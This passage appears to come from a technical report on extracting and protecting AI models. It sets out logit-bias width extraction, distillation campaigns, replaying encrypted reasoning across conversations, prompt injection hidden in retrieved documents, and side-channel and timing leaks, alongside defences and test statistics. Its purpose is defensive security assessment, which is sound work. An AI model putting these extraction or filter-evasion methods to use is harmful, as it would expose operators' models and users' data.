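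Some services return numbers with their answers, and these numbers can directly reveal facts about the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used such numbers to measure the width of commercial language models. The width is the length of the hidden state, which the last layer multiplies by a matrix *W* to score every token.

Take a toy model with a width of 2 and four tokens, whose scores for a hidden state (*u*, *v*) are *u*, *v*, *u* + *v* and 2*u* − *v*. Three prompts produce these results:

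| Hidden state (secret) | Scores (visible) |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| (4, 3) | 4, 3, 7, 5 |

The third row of scores is the sum of the first two. Any further row would also be a combination of the first two, because two numbers determine all four scores. The rank of a table is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a combination of the others. Here it is 2, the same as the width. In general, if *Q* holds the scores for many prompts and *H* holds their hidden states, then *Q* = *WH*, and the rank of *Q* cannot exceed the width. With enough varied prompts, it normally equals the width.

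Real scores never combine exactly because they are rounded, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looked for the point where these values suddenly drop. On five of six open models, the estimate differed from the true width by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

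Commercial services didn't return every score. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to any token's score. The attacker adds a large bias *B* to token *i* so that it enters the top five, then compares it with the token *R* that was already the likeliest:

*z<sub>i</sub>* − *z<sub>R</sub>* = *y<sub>i</sub>* − *y<sub>R</sub>* − *B*

Here *z* is a token's original score and *y* is the log-probability the service returns. If *B* is 20 and token *i*'s returned log-probability is 11 higher than *R*'s, its original score was 9 lower than *R*'s.

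Each query reveals four scores this way. To measure a width of 2,048, the attacker needs scores for slightly more than 2,048 tokens on each of slightly more than 2,048 prompts, which takes just over a million short queries. Carlini and colleagues measured the width of OpenAI's babbage model for $2 and that of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for $200. OpenAI confirmed both widths.

They also recovered babbage's whole final matrix, *W*, for $12, but only up to an unknown transformation. For any invertible matrix *G*, replacing *W* with *WG* and adjusting the hidden states to match produces the same scores. Quantisation might remove this ambiguity, because very few versions of the matrix would consist entirely of permitted values. But finding the right version is hard in general. They also saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

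OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested replacing the bias option with a list of banned tokens, or refusing requests that use a bias and also ask for probabilities. Refusing those requests mainly makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Even without any probabilities, the team's best method recovered a score in 3.7 queries on average.

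A model's width is more useful to an attacker who can also count its layers through a side channel. Alhalawani and colleagues could see all 16 transformer layers of Llama 3.2 1B in the emissions from a Raspberry Pi while it generated one token. By a common rule of thumb, such layers have about 12 × layers × width² weights. With 16 layers and a width of 2,048, that is about 805 million, and the token table adds 263 million. The total of 1.07 billion is close to the model's actual size of about 1.2 billion. Llama's design is public, but the same arithmetic would work on a secret model.

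### Copying without a leak

For a commercial language model, the larger loss may come through the public interface. Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, requires neither the original's architecture nor its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic reported 16 million distillation exchanges and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

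Later reports describe larger campaigns. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone. That figure comes from Anthropic, and Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

People who copy models especially want the reasoning that a model writes for itself before it answers, because it includes steps that the answer leaves out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains how attackers tried to get this reasoning from OpenAI. The company encrypts the reasoning and gives it to the customer's program, which sends it back with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The attackers copied encrypted reasoning from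 one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that matched an extraction pattern, though some may have failed.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, nobody broke the company's encryption. The weakness was that the service would decrypt encrypted text for a model that an attacker could question. Independent researchers had found similar flaws at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by giving a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. Testing the cipher or either model by itself would have missed these flaws.

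### Testing as if the design were known

Keeping an architecture secret is a weak defence because the operator may not know when it has leaked. Even an operator who does know has to train a new model to replace the architecture, whereas replacing a leaked password takes minutes. Tests that assume the architecture is secret can also underestimate the risk. Testing AlexNet with surrogates of other designs would have given an attack success rate of about 11%, but an attacker with ModelSpy could achieve 44%.

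Input-output adversarial testing searches for inputs that make the deployed system misbehave or disclose something in its answers. Testers first decide what counts as a failure, such as revealing a hidden instruction. People then write prompts by hand, which works well for unusual ideas like moving encrypted text between conversations. An automated search can try many more prompts. A language model proposes a prompt, a program scores the deployed system's reply, and the language model uses the score to improve its next attempt.

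The search can be black-box, or white-box if testers have the weights. In a white-box search, testers can directly calculate the best change to every pixel of an image. Text consists of separate tokens that can't be changed by small amounts, so testers can only use the calculation to identify promising token swaps, which they then try.

A white-box search that finds no failures is better evidence of safety than a black-box search that finds none, though a cleverer search might still find one. When a white-box search finds a failure, the testers should try the same input on the live service, because its filters may block it. The testers need to know whether the model or only the filter is preventing harm.

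### How often do attacks still succeed?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of an automated test on its own models. The attacks were adaptive, meaning they changed in response to the defences. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a Chinese-language news report, the test was black-box and the figures combine results from six attacking models.

| What the attacks tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
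|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The earlier figures show that a deployed frontier system can fail this kind of test about half the time. OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such requests, added filters for prompts and answers, and tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the service now discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the new models' reasoning. OpenAI made these changes together, so the figures in the table do not separate their effects.

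With a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, a large campaign would probably succeed at least once. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,500. In 16,000 attempts, they could expect 32 successes. Real attempts are not independent, and an average can hide a single method that nearly always works. A useful report would therefore include the success rate of the best attack as well as the average.

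The test also covers only hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes training copies on ordinary answers, reasoning summaries and records of tool use, then comparing them with copies trained on the full reasoning. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that training on the full reasoning generally produced better results on cybersecurity benchmarks. Hiding the reasoning makes copying less effective, but a rival can still learn from everything customers see.

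Anthropic measures its defences by how much data rivals obtain. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests a reduction of about 90% to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that this figure refers to tokens of extracted reasoning, and that Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1%. Like OpenAI's test, this is a company's assessment of its own defences, and it can't count extraction that the company fails to recognise.

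### Why the served version needs its own test

Companies often test a model after training, then change it before customers use it. One such change, quantisation, slightly alters nearly every weight, which can reverse a close decision. For example, a filter might have the weights 0.12, −0.5, 0.31 and 0.05 and block a request when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. For the inputs 0, 0.6, 1 and 0, the sum is −0.3 + 0.31 = 0.01, so the filter blocks the request. Quantising to 4-bit integers from −7 to 7 multiplies each weight by 14 and rounds the result, so 0.31 is stored as 4 and used as 4/14, or about 0.286. The sum falls to about −0.014, and the filter lets the request through.

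Most inputs are not this close to the boundary, but adversarial testing looks for those that are. A test of the original weights can therefore miss inputs that fool the quantised version. It can also find failures that customers could never trigger.

Serving software can create leaks that the trained model itself does not have. Foerster and colleagues' attack on shared batches worked only because the server chose one rounding scale for several users. The software may also combine neighbouring operations to save time. Xiao and colleagues found that this sometimes made ModelSpy miss a normalisation layer, though overall accuracy hardly changed. A leakage test should therefore use the same software, settings and type of chip as the live service, and the operator should repeat it after each major update.

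### TVLA and what it can detect

An evaluator who reads only a model's answers will miss most of the leaks described so far, such as a faster reply from a shared cache. Carlini and colleagues excluded timing from their attack by assuming that the service revealed only its replies. Many input-output tests make the same assumption without stating it.

The most common test for leakage through power and emissions is test vector leakage assessment (TVLA). It compares traces from a fixed input with traces from random inputs at each moment, using the same *t*-test that Kurian and colleagues applied to their interchangeable layers. A score above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak. TVLA is much quicker than an attack because the tester doesn't need a model of how the chip uses power and doesn't try to recover anything.

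Horvath and colleagues ran the test in two ways before they attacked the Tensor Cores. They compared fixed inputs with random inputs, then fixed weights with random weights, and used the results to decide where to put the probe. The weight test is more relevant to theft. A chip can fail the input test simply because it loads different pictures into memory, and an attacker who chose those pictures learns nothing new from that.

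A chip can pass TVLA and still leak. Suppose the average signal is 10.02 for the fixed input and 10.00 for random inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 10,000 traces in each set, *t* is 2.8 and the chip passes. With 40,000, *t* is 5.7 and it fails. A pass applies only to the number of traces, probe position and fixed input used in the test. The basic test also compares only averages, so it misses leaks that appear when an attacker combines measurements from two points in time, as in second-order attacks on masking.

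Failing the test also does not prove that anyone can extract the weights or the text. Some failures happen by chance, because even with no leak, *t* goes above 4.5 or below −4.5 about seven times in a million. Alhalawani and colleagues recorded about 11 million samples per trace, so roughly 76 would cross the threshold by chance. Testers can guard against this by repeating the measurement and counting only moments that fail both times.

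Alhalawani and colleagues compared traces of different words instead of fixed and random inputs. They found a clear difference that consistently exceeded the threshold, so chance does not explain it. However, their networks could identify the words reliably only after the researchers converted the traces into spectrograms. The test correctly detected a leak, but its result could not be used to predict how much an attacker would recover.

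### Timing audits

A timing audit applies the same statistics to a running service. The tester prepares two kinds of request that differ only in the secret. For example, another account might have already sent the opening of some prompts but not others. The tester must send the requests in random order, or a change in traffic during the test could look like a leak. Each cache measurement also needs new text, because the server stores the tester's own requests.

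Small timing differences take many measurements to detect. By Addagada's figures, a cached block of 16 tokens saves about 1 ms. If response times vary with a standard deviation of 10 ms, the tester needs about 6,700 requests of each kind for a 90% chance of a *t* above 4.5. With 100 of each, the expected *t* is 0.7, and the audit would almost certainly miss the leak. A few very slow replies can distort an average, so it helps to compare medians as well.

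Auditors who find no leak should report how large a leak they could have missed. With 6,700 requests of each kind and a measured difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.34 ms. That rules out a difference as large as the time saved on a full block, but not the time saved on a single token, which is about 0.06 ms.

### Planting a secret

A tester can also plant a secret in one place and try to recover it from another. For example, they could put a random eight-digit number in one account's prompt, then look for it from a second account, from a program on the same machine or in a recording of the encrypted traffic. A random guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right, so even one success is strong evidence of a leak. Random numbers also avoid the lenient scoring that inflated some published results on reconstructed conversations, because a language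 model can't fill in missing digits from context.

That same property makes random numbers a poor substitute for ordinary text, where an attacker can fill gaps. The tester should therefore plant realistic sentences too. One way is to write two equally plausible messages, identical except that one mentions asthma and the other diabetes, and flip a coin to decide which to send. A second person, who sees only the side channel, then says which was sent. In 100 trials, random guessing would give about 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 65 or more would occur by luck about once in 570 such tests.

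## How much protection do several layers give together?

Planting a secret tests one leak at a time, but a deployed network usually has several, and no single protection covers them all. Defence in depth means using different protections so that the failure of one does not expose the weights or the users' text. How much it helps depends on how many layers work against a given attack and whether one fault can disable several of them.

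### Which protection works against which attacker?

In the table below, "raises cost" means that the attack remains possible but takes more time, skill or equipment.

| Protection | Someone near the device | Co-tenant | Machine's operator | Network eavesdropper | Ordinary user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shielding | Raises cost | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Masking | Raises cost | Raises cost of power-based attacks | Raises cost of power-based attacks | Does nothing | Does nothing |
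| TEE | Does nothing | Raises cost | Raises cost | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| One customer per machine | Does nothing | Prevents | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Separate caches | Does nothing | Raises cost | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents cache probing |
| Packet padding | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Raises cost | Does nothing |
| Monitoring | Does nothing | Detects | Detects, if someone else runs it | Does nothing | Detects |
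| Adversarial testing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Raises cost |

The number of layers protecting a service depends on the attacker. A service that uses all eight protections has only one against an eavesdropper. It has two in principle against an attacker with an antenna, masking and shielding, but nobody has demonstrated masking on a data-centre GPU, so in practice it has only shielding.

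### Multiplying the misses

Suppose layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m<sub>i</sub>*. If the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability

*P* = *m*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>2</sub> × … × *m<sub>n</sub>*

Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks let through 0.1%.

A layer that has no effect on a channel has *m* = 1, so adding it leaves *P* unchanged. For example, encryption hides the contents of memory, and oblivious RAM disguises which addresses a program uses, but Banerjee and colleagues point out that neither protects the timing of data transfers. Against an attacker who measures that timing, the two layers have a combined *m* of 1 × 1 = 1.

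The same thing happens with filters around a language model. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through the example of an insurer's assistant, using made-up but plausible detection rates. The model refuses 60% of malicious instructions typed by a user, a filter on prompts catches 70% and a filter on answers catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% succeed. If the attacker hides the instruction in a document that the assistant looks up, the same three layers let through 42%, partly because the prompt filter doesn't check the document. None of the three layers stops a user who asks for a file they have no right to read. Only an access check on each document does, and it cuts the success rate from 100% to 2%.

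Wrongful refusals also accumulate across layers. If two filters wrongly block fractions *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> of legitimate requests, together they block 1 − (1 − *f*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>2</sub>). In the insurer example, they block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

### When one flaw defeats several layers

The product is far too optimistic if the layers have a weakness in common. Let *c* be the probability that a single flaw defeats all of them. Then

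*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>…*m<sub>n</sub>*

With three layers at 10% and *c* = 5%, *P* is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times the original 0.1%. A fourth layer at 10% would reduce it to 5.0%, while halving *c* would reduce it to 2.6%. An operator in this position should look for the shared flaw before adding another layer.

Some shared flaws are easy to find:

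- **One driver.** The *PAGE404* attack crossed between a GPU's partitions through the driver they share.
- **One vendor's attestation keys.** A customer who checks a processor and a GPU separately appears to have two layers. The researchers behind *TEE.fail* got past both after stealing a key for the processor alone.
- **One administrator account.** If the same login can merge users' caches, switch off monitoring and lift the limit on outgoing data, those protections are only as strong as its password.

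The stolen key can belong to a third party rather than the victim. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), describes how attackers in 2011 broke into DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites. They issued false certificates and exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users.

Using different suppliers makes a shared flaw less likely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most heavily protected AI systems, requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each link between sites. It also requires two people to approve critical operations on the weights, so that no administrator can carry them out alone. But products from different suppliers can still share a flaw if they use the same code. Similarly, Darapaneni and colleagues warn that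 a language model that checks another model's answers may be vulnerable to the same attack if both come from the same family, and that two filters that cannot process Telugu in Latin letters will both miss an attack written that way.

Independence can also fail because one successful attack makes the next easier. The attack on weights in *BarraCUDA* assumes the attacker knows the architecture, and ModelSpy can recover an architecture with an antenna. Banerjee and colleagues argue that combining attacks in this way lets an attacker start with much less knowledge or access than any of the later attacks requires.

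### Layers that work against each other

Adding one protection can weaken another. An operator who loses 15% of a GPU's speed to confidential mode may want to recover it by sharing the prefix cache between customers. The TEE then still prevents the operator from reading customers' data, but an ordinary user can time replies to find out what other people have asked.

Encryption can keep a monitor from detecting attacks. TEEs disable performance counters while protected code runs, which stops a spy from reading them but also prevents an operator from using them to notice a cache attack.

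Packet padding can undermine a limit on outgoing data. In Cloudflare's published example, the random strings used as padding were about a fifth the size of the packets. If a service sends 1 TB a day and a fifth of it is padding, an intruder who can choose the padding can hide 200 GB of encrypted weights in it each day. The intruder could copy out a 1 TB model in five days, and a check on the answer's words would not detect it. The operator can prevent this by adding the padding on a separate server, after the traffic has passed the limit.

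Monitoring creates more data that could be stolen, since a complete log of requests is, as Darapaneni and colleagues note, a new store of personal data. They suggest keeping only a hash of most content, and the full text only where someone relied on an answer or the system flagged it.

### Where RAND's security levels put side channels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights, each aimed at a more capable attacker.

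| Level | Attacker it should stop | Independent layers | Main measures relevant to side channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | None listed |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Not specified | None listed |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Two | Searches for unauthorised devices; a limit on queries per account |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Four | Protection of stored weights against the simplest emission attacks; confidential computing; no devices nearby |
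| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Eight | Added noise and time delays; constant inference time |

The protection depends heavily on whether the layers are independent. If each layer independently missed half of all attacks, two would let through 25%, four 6.3% and eight 0.4%. With a 5% chance of a shared flaw that defeats every layer, eight would let through 5.4%. These miss rates are illustrative, since RAND gives none.

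A language model service that hid all timing differences by keeping inference time constant would have to make every user wait as long as if nothing were cached, and it would lose the speedup from speculative decoding.

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. It also described confidential computing, which SL4 calls for "when available", as not ready for production. That has partly changed, because operators can now run large models on confidential GPUs with a performance loss of a few per cent. But the physical attacks on TEEs published in 2025 show that confidential computing does not yet stop the kind of attacker the top levels are meant to protect against.

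The experts disagreed most about these levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Side-channel attacks were among the threats they disagreed about most.

Thiergart and colleagues, whose task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, would control emissions through the way the data centre is built. They would keep the weights in a building with radio shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices, on a network with no outside connection, and process them on machines in shielded racks. If everything else fails, a physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to stop the weights from leaving. Companies have to plan much of this years ahead because they can't add it quickly to a finished data centre.

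The draft also names what is still missing:

- Commercial AI chips do not count physical attacks as part of the threat they protect against.
- On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the processor's TEE, so the GPU is not an independent layer.
- Current chips cannot stop an attacker from extracting data through a combination of operations that are each permitted.
- Nobody can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data.

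Official guidance is less specific. The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. The catalogue's control on emissions calls for organisations to follow national policy according to the category or classification of their information, but it does not specify what a company should do about emissions from a commercial chatbot's GPUs.

The isolated network in the SL5 draft covers only training and internal use. RAND likewise exempts weights in production from complete isolation and calls for more research on how to protect them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

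Design knowledge can leak as well as the weights, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out five separate levels for it. Such knowledge can escape in a short conversation or a glance at a screen, and a limit on outgoing data adds no protection against that kind of leak (*m* = 1).

### Has anyone measured the layers together?

Both sets of requirements rest on expert judgement. They list measures that should work, without testing how often an attacker gets past all of them. Research papers have much the same gap. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences and matches each defence to the threats it addresses. This mapping can reveal a threat that no defence addresses, but not whether two defences fail together. Banerjee and colleagues observe that researchers often study the parts of an AI system in isolation.

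Testing the parts separately can miss real failures. *TEE.fail* and the extraction of OpenAI's encrypted reasoning both exploited the way components fit together.

A joint test of two layers is simple in principle. Suppose testers run 1,000 attacks against a system with only layer A switched on, then the same 1,000 with only layer B, and each layer misses 100. If the layers fail independently, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 60 do, the layers share a weakness, and the combined miss rate is 6% instead of the expected 1%. For power and timing attacks, testers would compare the number of measurements an attacker needs, because most defences against these attacks cause delay without blocking individual attempts.

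### Isn't ordinary theft easier?

A sensible attacker would try a stolen password before a side-channel attack. RAND lists 38 ways to get at model weights, and side channels are only one of them. Others include forgotten copies, bribed staff and badly configured storage. In 2023, a Microsoft access token with overly broad permissions exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including passwords and keys. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked by 2024.

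The objection is mostly right for the weights of a large cloud model, which many experts consider too numerous to leak in full through a side channel. The key that decrypts them is a more plausible target, because a typical key has only 256 bits, while a 1 TB model has 8 trillion. *TEE.fail* recovered an attestation key from a single signature. An attacker who has copied an encrypted weight file by ordinary means could use a side channel to get the key that decrypts it.

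The objection is much weaker for users' text, because an eavesdropper on a café network needs no password to record packets. It also doesn't help the maker of a device that the attacker has bought. Strong passwords and careful staff are worth having first, but RAND warns that extra spending on defence against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in defence against another.

### A cloud language-model service

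Consider a company that runs a closed model for the public in a guarded data centre. A reasonable order, with the best value first, would be:

| Protection | What it adds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few people with access to the weights, and a second person's approval | Blocks the easiest thefts | Staff time |
| A separate rounding scale for each token | Removes one leak between users in a batch | None; can be faster |
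| Separate prefix caches, with only public instructions shared | Stops users from probing each other's prompts | About 2% in an estimate for relay services |
| Padding and grouping of packets | Makes topics harder to identify | Roughly a fifth more traffic for padding, and a short delay for grouping |
| No other company's programs on the machines | Removes co-tenants | Little, if the service keeps the machines busy |
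| Limits and checks on outgoing data | In one test, raised the time to steal a 1 TB model from one day to over 200 | Work to find and reduce legitimate traffic |
| Confidential GPU mode | Stops system software from reading weights and text | Often 1% to 3% of speed when tuned; 15% or more when not |
| A shielded building | Blocks antennas | High |

The order depends on whom the company distrusts. If it rents its machines, confidential mode belongs near the top, because the provider's staff are a more likely threat than someone with an antenna. If anyone can download the model, the company can drop the measures that protect only the weights, and those that protect users come first. Shielding is last because researchers have not yet recovered an architecture or weights from a data-centre GPU at a distance. A company that expects state attackers can't wait for them to do so, because it has to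 build shielding in from the start.

### A camera in a customer's hands

If an attacker buys a security camera that recognises faces with a small private neural network, guards, monitoring and shielding no longer help. Banerjee and colleagues add that physical possession allows direct attacks such as memory dumps and the use of debug ports.

The cheapest useful step is to encrypt the stored weights and disable those ports, which prevents simple copying but has no effect on emissions. If the chip does its multiplications one at a time, the next step is to shuffle them, and then to add noise. Masking has stronger evidence, but it needs a specially designed chip and adds a lot of overhead.

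Suppose an attack on the unprotected camera needs 300,000 traces. At 30 pictures a second, collecting them takes 2.8 hours. If shuffling multiplies the number of traces by 16 and noise multiplies it by another 4, the attacker needs 19.2 million traces, which takes 7.4 days. If a better attack needed only 10,000 traces against the unprotected camera, collecting enough to overcome the same two defences would take less than six hours. *Kraken*'s best result suggests that an improvement of this size is possible.

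Every camera of the same model also contains the same weights, so an attacker who extracts them from one camera has the network from all of them. The maker can't change the weights in a stolen copy. A maker that must keep its network secret should run it on its own servers and put only a less valuable one in the camera. The customer's pictures then have to cross the internet, and the company has to protect them on the way.
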